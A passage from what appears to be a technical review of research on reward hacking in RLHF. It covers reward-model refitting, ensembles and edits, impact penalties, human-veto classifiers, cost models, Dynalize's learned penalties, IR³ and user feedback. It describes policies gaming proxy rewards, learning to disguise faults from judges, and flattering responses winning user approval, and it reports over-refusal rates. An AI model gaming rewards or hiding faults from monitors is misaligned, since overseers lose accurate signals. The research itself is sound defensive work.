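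One of these options fits each reward model to only the latest 1,000 comparisons, no more than the first round used. Its improvement therefore suggests that labels on recent behaviour are more useful than the same number of labels on the starting policy's behaviour. The recent labels cover the responses that exploited the previous reward model, so the new one can learn to score those responses lower.

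Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model was trained on 4,000 comparisons. Training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than training on the latest round alone, so the advantage of pooling probably comes more from the number of labels than from the mixture of old and new behaviour.

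The first round used only 1,000 labels, which complicates the comparison. Gao and colleagues' proxies needed roughly 2,000 before they improved much on chance. That threshold may not apply to different models, but a weak first reward model would make later rounds look more helpful. A single round with 4,000 labels on the original policy's responses would have shown how much of the improvement came from retraining, but Wolf and colleagues did not include one.

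Both responses in a pair also come from the same policy. If the latest policy hacks in nearly every response, most of its pairs contain two hacks. Most older pairs contain two ordinary responses, so even the pooled data include few direct comparisons between a hack and an honest answer. The simulator method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing each new policy with a reference policy. Wolf and colleagues did not try pairs that mix responses from different rounds.

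### Combining old reward models

Developers who don't want to refit on a growing dataset could keep the old reward models and combine their scores. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores brought no significant gain over using the latest model alone. Averaging the models' parameters into a single model gave similar results and took less compute to run.

A likely reason is that old reward models keep their errors. Suppose the first reward model gives a hack 14 points, the second has learned to give it 0, and both give an honest answer 6. The hack averages 7 points and the honest answer 6, so the policy still gains by hacking. Taking the lowest score instead gives the hack 0 and removes the incentive, but if an old model scores a good response too low, that error remains too.

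With 160-million-parameter models, both the average and the lowest score improved considerably and came close to the scores from pooled data by the fourth round. Larger reward models presumably make fewer errors, so fewer carry over into the combination. Pooling may therefore have less of an advantage over the other methods with the much larger reward models that companies can afford.

### Where to restart the policy

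Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable option. The new policy starts with none of the last round's exploits, and the new reward model has already been trained on examples of them. But the policy has to relearn everything useful in 6,000 steps each round, which Wolf and colleagues consider a limit on what the method can achieve.

When training continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that sampled comparisons in the same way but restarted from the original policy improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy sometimes produces, so a policy that almost always hacks leaves few honest answers to reinforce, however accurate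 the new reward model is.

Average performance improved steadily when each round started from a point between the previous round's starting and final parameters, especially with the larger reward model. This method did not fix the runs that had overoptimized most, and after four rounds it still had not caught up with restarting from the original parameters. Wolf and colleagues suggest it might catch up with more rounds.

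These results undermine the assumptions behind the earlier prediction, because the formula describes a policy that continues from one round to the next, and that arrangement failed here. Each round trained well past its peak, so this isn't a clean test of the formula. But the results show that refitting the reward model can't be relied on to repair a policy that has already gone wrong. A developer who discovers severe hacking in a deployed system may need to return to an earlier version of the policy as well as refit the reward.

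### Why the gains shrink and some overoptimization remains

Most methods improved little after the third round. As the proxy's scores for the policy's responses get closer to the gold model's, each retraining has less error to correct. Some overoptimization still remained after four rounds under every combination of choices.

Wolf and colleagues looked for its source by comparing the distributions of proxy and gold scores on unseen instructions. They rescaled both to the same mean and variance, then measured the maximum mean discrepancy, which is near zero when two samples appear to come from the same distribution. In every round, the discrepancy fell until the policy's responses resembled those used to fit the reward model, then rose as the policy moved away from them. It rose fastest in the first round. This fits the explanation that each policy eventually moves beyond the behaviour that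 its reward model's labels cover.

The statistic can reveal disagreement but can't prove agreement, because it doesn't account for which response received which score. If the proxy reversed the gold model's ranking and the scores were symmetric around their mean, the two distributions would be identical.

It is also unclear whether more rounds would ever remove the problem. The cycle would settle if researchers trained a policy on a reward model, refitted the reward model to that policy's responses, and got the same reward model back. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem from research on *performative prediction*, which studies models that change the data they later have to predict. The theorem guarantees that the cycle converges steadily to such a reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Policy training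 doesn't generally meet this condition. When two very different responses have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the reward model can reverse their order and make the policy switch from one to the other.

### Larger models and many more labels

The models in the four-round experiment are far smaller than those in current products. Each set of four rounds took about 35 hours on one graphics processor, plus about 18 hours to score the results with the gold model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It did not repeat the cycle, but its results help explain why additional labels bring diminishing gains.

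All the responses came from one fixed policy, and each proxy was fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The value of n at which best-of-n selection gave the highest gold score rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to fit the proxy. A plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest proxy about equally well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

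Applied to Wolf and colleagues' pooled data, this rule would give the following steps:

| Comparisons | √(log M) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.63 | |
| 2,000 | 2.76 | 0.13 |
| 3,000 | 2.83 | 0.07 |
| 4,000 | 2.88 | 0.05 |

The fourth batch of 1,000 labels helps less than half as much as the second. Returns would therefore diminish even if each round's labels were equally informative.

Aouad and colleagues derive the rule from a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that

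gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence that developers allow and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and in this model nothing is known about the rest. The policy can therefore do no better on average than pick the best relevant response among those covered, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The bound also suggests how far to train. K should grow with log(pM), so doubling the number of labels justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence.

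The experiment is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for this explanation. All the test prompts were new, so the proxies had to generalize to responses that no comparison covered. Each increase in M also added prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the measured gain may come from the greater variety of prompts.

The proof assumes developers choose which responses to compare without any information about their rewards. Retraining each round breaks this assumption, because earlier labels shape the policy that produces the next pairs. The bound therefore doesn't apply to the deployment loop, which could in principle make better use of each label. Aouad and colleagues leave this adaptive collection, along with policy training and human labels, for future work.

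### Making the reward model harder to exploit

Refitting deals with exploits after a policy has found them, while other methods try to make the reward model more robust beforehand. An early approach was to fit several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this with the gold reward model method. A hack that raises one model's score may not raise the others', so the policy gains less from it. The approach fails when all the models make the same mistake, which may happen if they were trained on similar data. According to Wolf and colleagues, averaging the scores brought only limited improvements in that earlier work too.

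Developers can also train a reward model on adversarial examples, responses written to fool it. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a method that edits the reward model without training it. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs, each matching a good response with one that has a flaw, such as an unsupported citation or a missing caveat. For questions about law, policy and compliance, a language model rewrote good responses to include one flaw each while keeping their length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. Eight open reward models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. Some flaws fooled them far more often, and one model preferred the good response in only 21% of pairs where the other response was missing its caveats.

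HARVE edits only the reward model's output layer. This layer receives a list of numbers h, called the hidden state, from the language model, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, so that r = w · h. The method takes pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers the flawed response and averages the differences between their hidden states. This gives a direction for each type of flaw. It then subtracts from w the part that lies along those directions:

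w′ = w − αPw

P is the projection onto the directions, and α now sets the strength of the edit. The new score is r − α(Pw · h), so the edit builds a learned penalty into the reward model.

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, which roughly track accuracy and polish and each have a weight of 1. A good response with hidden state (2, 1) scores 3, and a flawed one with (1, 3) scores 4. The direction from good to flawed is (−1, 2). With α = 1, the weights become (1.2, 0.6) and both responses score 3. With α = 1.25, they become (1.25, 0.5), so the good response still scores 3 but the flawed one drops to 2.75. With α = 1, the edit only produces a tie on the average misjudged pair, which may be why the researchers chose values above 1 for all eight models.

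For each model, they targeted the three or four types of flaw that it handled worst in the professional questions. The table shows the share of pairs in which the model preferred the good response, as a simple average over the eight models. RM-Bench is a separate test that covers chat, code, mathematics and safety.

| | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 62.3% | 79.9% | 56.4% |
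| Trained on adversarial examples | 69.6% | 82.1% | 57.0% |
| Edited with HARVE | 86.2% | 80.9% | 61.7% |

The improvement on targeted flaws is 24 percentage points by this calculation, while the paper's text gives 21.1. Liu and colleagues also write that performance on the other flaws improved for every model, but in their detailed results it fell for three of the eight. About half of the average gain on RM-Bench comes from a single model. The researchers also considered RM-Bench scores when they chose α, so RM-Bench is not an independent test.

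The edit could still be useful during deployment because it needs few examples. The training set had only about 20 pairs for each type of flaw in the professional questions, and the method used only the pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly. Developers could apply it soon after discovering a new exploit, without first collecting thousands of comparisons. But it requires access to the reward model's hidden states and final weights, and it doesn't work on judges that give their verdicts as text.

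Liu and colleagues tested the edited reward models only on fixed pairs and did not train a policy against them. Training would push a policy toward whatever the edited model still overrates, including flaws outside the removed directions. In another project, researchers retrained a reward model on the hacks they had discovered, but a policy hacked it again.

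## Experiments with penalties learned from observed behaviour

Ideally, developers would write a penalty before deployment, in terms general enough to cover faults nobody has seen yet. Researchers have tried this with *impact penalties*, which lower an agent's reward when it disrupts its surroundings more than the task requires.

### Penalties written in advance

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, train an agent on

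r − β · d(current state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure, *relative reachability*, looks at the options the agent has closed off:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, on a scale from 0, if it can never get there, to 1. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so it receives a larger penalty.

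The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. In one small grid, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the customer eats the sushi. In another grid, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, since it would have broken anyway. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, and by counting delayed effects.

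With this baseline, relative reachability produced the intended behaviour in all three grids used to test it. But the researchers chose β using a measure of true performance that they hid from the agent. Calculating relative reachability exactly also requires the reachability of every state from every other state, which is impractical in anything more complex than a small grid.

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, tried a cruder impact penalty in a larger gridworld. Its cells follow Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns grow, move and die out according to how many living neighbours each cell has. The agent earns points for building or removing marked patterns. Green patterns elsewhere on the board are fragile, while devices called spawners keep producing yellow patterns at random. The penalty subtracts λ for every cell that departs from its starting state and returns λ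 when the cell goes back. These are the results for removing patterns on boards with spawners, where 1 is the largest possible disruption:

| λ | Share of task completed | Disruption of green patterns | Disruption of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The yellow measure is about 0.1 even when the agent touches nothing, because the patterns change by chance. Each new yellow cell counted as a departure from the starting state, so the agent could reduce its penalty by removing it. As a result, an agent that otherwise left the yellow patterns alone destroyed nearly all of them under a penalty of 0.5. At λ = 1.5, the agent stopped damaging the patterns but also stopped doing its task.

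On boards without spawners, the penalty reduced side effects, but the agent did somewhat worse at its task. Wainwright and Eckersley had not expected the penalty to work well with changing patterns, and it used the same starting-state baseline that caused trouble with the sushi. So the result isn't evidence against relative reachability, but it does show that a designer has to know a lot in advance, including which changes would have happened anyway. Somebody watching the agent wipe out the yellow patterns could have spotted the fault within minutes.

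### A classifier trained on human vetoes

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used a person's interventions to identify the behaviour to penalise. The person watched an agent learn an Atari game and blocked any action about to cause an outcome the researchers had defined as catastrophic. Each time, the person substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty in place of its usual reward. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the "Blocker", to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the person would have intervened. The Blocker then replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

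A missed catastrophe was worse than a false alarm, so the researchers set the Blocker's threshold low enough to catch nearly every catastrophe while still letting the agent learn the game.

In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers. The agents caused no catastrophes in either game under this scheme and still played well, whereas agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each. Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe in that game was dying on the first level, which can happen in many ways. The Blocker cut deaths from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000, but it did not eliminate them, as the agent had found situations that the Blocker misjudged.

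The Blocker learned from the agent's first hours of play, then had to judge the agent as it improved. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the overseer back when the agent's behaviour changes, which amounts to refitting the penalty on new behaviour. This was unnecessary in Pong, where the Blocker stopped every catastrophe by several other agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

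They also tested the penalty without the block. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any reward an agent could collect in an episode, so an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe, but the agents still caused them at a low rate. In Pong, the researchers traced this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it trains on newer experience. After avoiding the forbidden zone for a while, the agent had to enter it again to relearn how bad it was. Even an accurate and severe penalty may therefore have to stay in place after the behaviour has nearly stopped.

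The scheme needs a lot of human attention, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that some other Atari games would take years of it. They also chose only catastrophes that an overseer can avert at the last moment, and they slowed the games down to give the overseer time to react.

Later work in robotics reuses the idea. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, a method that treats the moment a person takes control as a negative reward and does not assume that the person's correction was close to the best one. *UniIntervene++* itself trains an intervention agent alongside the policy, so the agent keeps learning as the policy changes. A person can still take over as a backstop.

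### A cost model trained on harm labels

A veto only helps if someone can step in before the damage. Developers can collect written responses first and ask people afterwards which ones were harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to check each response against 14 categories of harm and mark it as safe or unsafe. The crowdworkers then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

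Crowdworkers avoid a confusing choice when they rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer, a complete, well-organized answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. With a single ranking, each crowdworker would have to decide how to trade one quality against the other.

Dai and colleagues fitted an ordinary reward model to the helpfulness rankings. To the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels they fitted a *cost model*, which is a learned penalty function. Rankings alone would leave its zero point arbitrary, as they do for any Bradley-Terry model. The safety labels fix the zero point, because training also fits the cost C of a response to

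P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C))

A cost of 0 means a 50% chance that people would call the response harmful. The chance is 88% at a cost of 2 and 12% at a cost of −2.

They then ran three rounds of training, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. In each round they sampled responses from the current model, collected new labels, fitted a new reward model and a new cost model, and used both to train the chat model. It came to handle most of the original safety prompts well, so from the second round the researchers searched by hand for prompts that still drew harmful responses and added them to the prompt set. Human evaluators judged the final model considerably more helpful and less harmful than the original.

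This procedure imitates the deployment loop, except that researchers find the weak points instead of users. Each round changed the prompts, the labels and both models together, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to refitting the cost model.

### A weight that rises when cost exceeds its limit

A fixed λ has to be guessed in advance and may not suit the policy that training produces. Dai and colleagues instead set a limit on the average cost and let training adjust λ. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the objective as the average of

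r − λ(c − d)

where d is the highest average cost that developers will accept. At any given moment λd is the same for every response, so the policy is training on the familiar r − λc. The difference is that λ now moves. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to models that also process images, gives an update equivalent to

new λ = λ · exp(α · λ · excess cost)

The excess cost is the recent average cost minus the limit, and α is a small step size. The penalty weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. With α = 0.1 and an excess cost of 2, λ rises from 1 to 1.22 and then to 1.56. If the average cost then falls to 1 below the limit, λ drops to 1.33. Dai and colleagues found that adjusting λ this way balanced helpfulness against harm better than a fixed weight did.

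The multiplier λ responds only to cost that the cost model detects. If the policy learns to write harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe, the measured cost falls and λ falls with it, so the penalty weakens just as the cost model becomes less reliable.

The limit also applies to the average cost across responses. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average 0, even though people would almost certainly call the last one harmful. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to keep every response below the limit, but found that hard with reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later attempts to improve on the average limit. HC-RLHF replaces it with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

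### How Dynalize writes penalties during training

Saunders and colleagues chose the catastrophes in advance, and Dai and colleagues chose the 14 categories of harm. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the choice to a language model that reads the policy's responses while the policy trains. Their method, Dynalize, keeps an ordinary reward model as the main source of reward and subtracts penalties from a changing list:

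r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ · Σ h_j(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r_RM is the reward model's score. The sum runs over the penalties active at training step t, and h_j is 1 if the response shows the behaviour that penalty j describes and 0 otherwise. Baldo and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

At each training step, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 32 prompts. Training reinforces the responses that score above the average for their prompt and discourages the rest. The penalties enter this process as follows:

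1. Every five steps, a large language model called the *proposer* reads 32 responses from the previous step, two for each of 16 prompts. It also sees their reward-model scores and whether each score was above the average for its prompt.
2. The proposer looks for faults in the above-average responses, because the reward model already discourages the others. It describes each fault in a sentence or two that another model could check against a single response.
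3. A proposed penalty survives only if the proposer finds the fault under at least two prompts. A second language-model pass rejects it if an active penalty already covers the same behaviour.
4. At most one new penalty per cycle enters the *penalty buffer*, which is the list of active penalties.
5. A smaller language model acts as judge. It checks every training response against the whole buffer in one pass.
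6. The buffer drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses in a step triggers it.

The proposer runs in the background, so it doesn't delay training. The updated list takes effect with the next batch of responses. The proposer is instructed to return an empty list rather than penalize genuine quality.

Each penalty a response triggers lowers its score by 0.5. Both reward models in the experiments follow the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a gap of 0.5 means people would prefer the higher-scoring response 62% of the time. One penalty can cancel a preference of at most that strength, so the break-even condition for deterring a hack still applies to each fault.

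### Results in counselling and creative writing

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In the clinical counselling task, the model wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient. The prompts came from 10,000 samples of real conversations, and the reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. In the creative writing task, the model wrote short stories for 12,414 prompts from a public dataset, and a public reward model scored the stories.

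The researchers estimated true quality with two benchmarks not used in training. In MindEval, the policy counsels 50 simulated patients for ten turns each, and then a language model rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a language model rates 96 stories on 22 criteria, and the result is converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Reward model only | Dynalize |
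|---|---|---|
| MindEval, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| MindEval, after 200 steps | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| EQ-Bench, after 200 steps | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward-model score late in training, counselling | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Reward-model score late in training, writing | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Training on the reward model alone led to the usual overoptimization, with the proxy score rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. Dynalize ended with lower proxy scores and higher benchmark scores. On both tasks, its final benchmark score was also higher than that of the best checkpoint from reward-model-only training, so even perfectly timed early stopping would not have matched it. With penalties, the MindEval score still fell by 0.12 points between the best checkpoint and the last, compared with 0.32 without them.

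The proposer found 20 faults in counselling and 15 in creative writing. The counselling faults included asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words at length and explaining how an exercise works without being asked. The writing faults included stories that carried on long after their natural end and villains who changed their minds after one short speech.

One pair of counselling replies shows the difference. A patient says that his wife made him smile today and that he met her for ice cream after her dentist's appointment. The policy trained without penalties replies as if he had described their first date, asks what she was like, and then asks whether he would rather talk about something else. The Dynalize policy asks whether they went to a special place or whether the outing was spontaneous.

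Dynalize's lead varied widely across MindEval's five criteria. Averaged over the last quarter of training, it was 1.14 points on whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic structure, but only 0.19 on clinical accuracy and competence. The criterion on natural replies accounts for about half of the overall lead and is also the closest to what the penalties describe. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Dynalize removes irritating habits than that it improves clinical judgement.

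Without penalties, the habits spread widely. By the end of training, over 90% of the replies from the reward-model-only policy showed at least one of the 20 counselling faults. Its replies averaged more than four faults each, compared with fewer than two for Dynalize. In creative writing, almost every story by the reward-model-only policy contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The pattern also reached the policy's reasoning traces, which the reward model never scored. The share of traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

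### From the first "Okay" to a penalty

At the start of counselling training, almost no replies began with "Okay". When the policy trained on the reward model alone, the share grew to about 60%. Under Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty that explicitly covered this opening entered the buffer.

That penalty was probably "Conversational filler before question", accepted at step 47, whose description gives "Okay, so" as an example. By then the buffer had accepted five other penalties, for habits such as over-long restatements and stacked questions. None of them stopped the spread of "Okay", which suggests that a penalty of this kind affects only the habit it describes.

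The method can take several cycles to detect a fault. If 5% of responses show a fault, evenly spread across prompts, a sample of two responses for each of 16 prompts contains it under at least two prompts about 47% of the time. If 1% of responses show it, this happens about 4% of the time. These figures assume that the proposer recognizes every instance. A verbal tic that is becoming common will soon turn up in the samples, but a rare fault could go unnoticed for many cycles, even if it does far more harm each time.

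Baldo and colleagues point out that beginning one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but beginning most replies that way is a problem. The judge, however, is given only a single reply and its conversation, so it can't detect whether the habit appears in 1% of replies or 60%. Every flagged "Okay" gets the same 0.5-point penalty. This is reasonable for a filler word, but a penalty on something useful in moderation, such as reassurance, could suppress it altogether.

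The rule for dropping penalties has a similar weakness, because a fault can return after its penalty is dropped. Rarer faults disappeared within a few steps and their penalties left the buffer, while the most common faults persisted at low rates, so their penalties stayed active. In creative writing, the penalty for excessive length was added at step 25 and had to be added again at step 45. The Pong agents also returned to a behaviour they had learned to avoid. Keeping every penalty permanently would prevent such gaps, but the judge would have to check a longer list, with more chances of a false alarm.

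The list also contains near-duplicates, despite the check for them. Five of the 20 counselling penalties concern unrequested explanations of why a symptom matters or how a technique works. If several were active together, a reply with one such explanation could lose 0.5 points under each of them.

### Retraining the reward model on the discovered hacks

The buffer also records the reward model's errors, so Baldo and colleagues tested whether they could use it to correct the reward model. For the preferred responses, they picked counselling rollouts that triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model. They paired each with a penalised response to the same prompt. This gave about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 or so before training a new reward model.

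Accuracy on the test set rose only slightly, from 78.48% to 78.61%. The MindEval score of a policy trained on the new reward model alone again rose and then fell, while its reward-model score kept rising. Dynalize, run with the new reward model, found 15 faults, most of them different from the original 20.

Some of the new faults look like overcorrections. Many of the original penalties dealt with padding, and the new list includes replies that are too short, such as closing a conversation with only "Night." The corrective pairs also targeted asking several questions at once but did not fully remove this fault, which appeared on both lists.

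Baldo and colleagues refitted the reward model only once, whereas pooled retraining over several rounds reduced overoptimization in experiments by Wolf and colleagues. The judge and the old reward model, not people, chose the preferred responses in the new pairs, so the pairs could pass on the errors of both. Even so, Baldo and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that a reward model is safe once developers have patched its known faults. Dynalize also reached higher benchmark scores than training on the new reward model alone, and it avoids having to refit the reward model and restart the policy.

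The policy also hacked the reward model in longer conversations. In another test, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each new reply with the earlier ones included in its input. Baldo and colleagues thought this might let the reward model penalise repetition, but the policy still hacked it, partly through the same behaviours as before. Dynalize again kept MindEval scores high.

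### What Dynalize could miss

The judge is a model that the policy can exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias term plus random noise, and describes hacking as training that increases the bias term. In a penalty, the bias might be a tendency to overlook a fault when the policy words it unusually. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests for this by grading the same responses with the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family, and checking whether the grades diverge.

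Baldo and colleagues counted the remaining faults with the same judge that applied the penalties during training. The low counts for Dynalize could therefore miss faults that the policy had learned to disguise. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) warn that penalizing the visible signs of misbehaviour can hide it instead of removing it.

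The benchmark scores are a better check because they did not involve the penalty judge. But language models produced those scores too, and the proposer, GLM 5.2, also played the simulated patients and was the main MindEval judge. To see whether this mattered, the researchers had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. Late in training, Dynalize led by 0.45 points in GLM 5.2's ratings and by 0.46 and 0.64 in those of the other two. No clinician or patient rated the conversations, and the counselling comparison used one training run per method.

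Each run also covered a single task with similar prompts throughout. A general assistant handles many tasks, and a habit that is a fault in counselling may be useful in coding. Outside researchers can't repeat the counselling experiment exactly, because the conversations are private and the reward model is proprietary.

Dynalize ran during training, with no live users. In a product, the proposer could read samples of live traffic instead, but the method can only detect a hack that already appears in the policy's responses. The delay between the first "Okay" and its penalty wastes some computation during training, but in a deployed product, real patients would receive the bad replies until the penalty took effect.

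### Inferring the hack from a trained policy

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trained policy. The method does not require access to the reward model used in training, only the ability to sample responses from the policy before and after training. It reconstructs the reward, separates out the part that encourages reward hacking, and retrains the policy without that part.

The reconstruction uses the formula for training with a KL penalty in reverse. If training made a response much more likely, that response must have had a high reward. For each prompt, Beigi and colleagues take one response from the trained policy and four from the original policy, and train a network to pick out the trained policy's response. The network's scores serve as the reconstructed reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

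Researchers tested the reconstruction method on policies they had trained with five known reward models. The reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real scores. New policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original policies, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

Next, they split each score into parts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a small number of active features. The reconstructed reward becomes a sum with one contribution from each feature. The researchers then supply about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacked responses. A feature counts as a hacking feature if it raises the reward on these examples and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. This gives

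reward = R_clean + R_hack

where R_hack adds up the contributions of the hacking features. In a test on responses that had grown too long, the method found 22 such features, associated with wordy elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists. Several of these resemble the counselling faults that Dynalize's proposer described in words.

Beigi and colleagues tried four repairs. In the first three, they used reinforcement learning to train the policy on R_clean alone, on R_clean minus a multiple of R_hack, or on R_clean with a limit on the average of R_hack. The version with a limit adjusts its multiplier during training, much as Safe RLHF does. In the fourth, they trained the policy on the best of 16 sampled responses to each prompt, without further reinforcement learning.

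The next table compares the repairs with the unrepaired policy and with a KL penalty. The gap is the proxy reward minus the score from another reward model, which stands in for the true reward. The last two columns show how often the policy refused harmless and harmful requests in a separate test of excessive caution.

| Training | True reward | Gap | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
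|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no repair | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| R_clean alone | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| R_clean minus R_hack | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| R_clean with a limit on R_hack | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Best of 16 responses | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

Subtracting R_hack reduced the gap by 78% and cut refusals of harmless requests by nearly two thirds, without making the policy more willing to answer harmful ones. A KL penalty helped much less. The adjustable multiplier did about as well as the fixed weight, and developers using it don't have to find the right weight by trial and error.

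Both methods penalize specific faults. Dynalize finds them without labelled hacks, but a language model must detect and describe each one. IR³ can penalize a feature that nobody has described, but someone must first collect examples of the hack, so it is poorly suited to hacks that developers did not anticipate. The responses that Dynalize's judge flags might supply those examples, though neither project tested this.

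IR³ also works only after training, so a deployed policy may have been reward hacking for weeks before anyone applies it. Beigi and colleagues describe moving the method into the training loop as an open problem.

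## Experiments on user feedback as the training signal

In the language model experiments described so far, paid workers or other models supplied the labels. A company with a live product can instead use its users' reactions, which cost almost nothing to collect. But the responses may have flattered or misled the users who react to them.

### What users' reactions measure

Users usually give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before they have acted on a response, so the ratings can't reflect the consequences. These ratings are also rare. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users leave them.

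Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations with Claude.ai. A conversation has this potential if it could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than usual. The researchers measured potential rather than actual harm, and they acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an assistant.

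Copying a response suggests that it was useful, but people copy factual answers far more often than casual conversation. An edit is more specific because it shows which words the user changed, but it doesn't show whether the user was correcting an error or adjusting the style. Any error the user missed also stays in the text.

A user's follow-up message can explain what was wrong with a response, but the complaint often applies only to that user. For example, someone who receives a pasta recipe and replies that it should be vegan hasn't found a fault in the recipe. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to sort complaints from real conversations. The model classed 47.9% of them as relevant to everyone who asks the same question. Two models then revised the criticized responses, with and without seeing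 the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

A language model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, but its judgments on these real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check. Agreement was much better in a second test, where the researchers had planted the errors. One error removed a condition from a database command, so the command deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Feedback also helped in this test, by 9 percentage points for the larger model and 35 for the smaller.

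*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) had reached a less favourable conclusion, finding that training on users' complaints improved scores on MTBench but not on a harder benchmark. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that automated evaluation hides some of the benefit. They took real cases where a revision made with the user's complaint fixed the problem and one made without it did not, and asked a judge to compare the two. The judge preferred the corrected revision in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. These experiments tested revisions of individual responses, so they don't settle whether training on complaints works, but they suggest that developers who rely on a judge to check a retrained policy could miss real improvements.

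### Simulated users who reward manipulation

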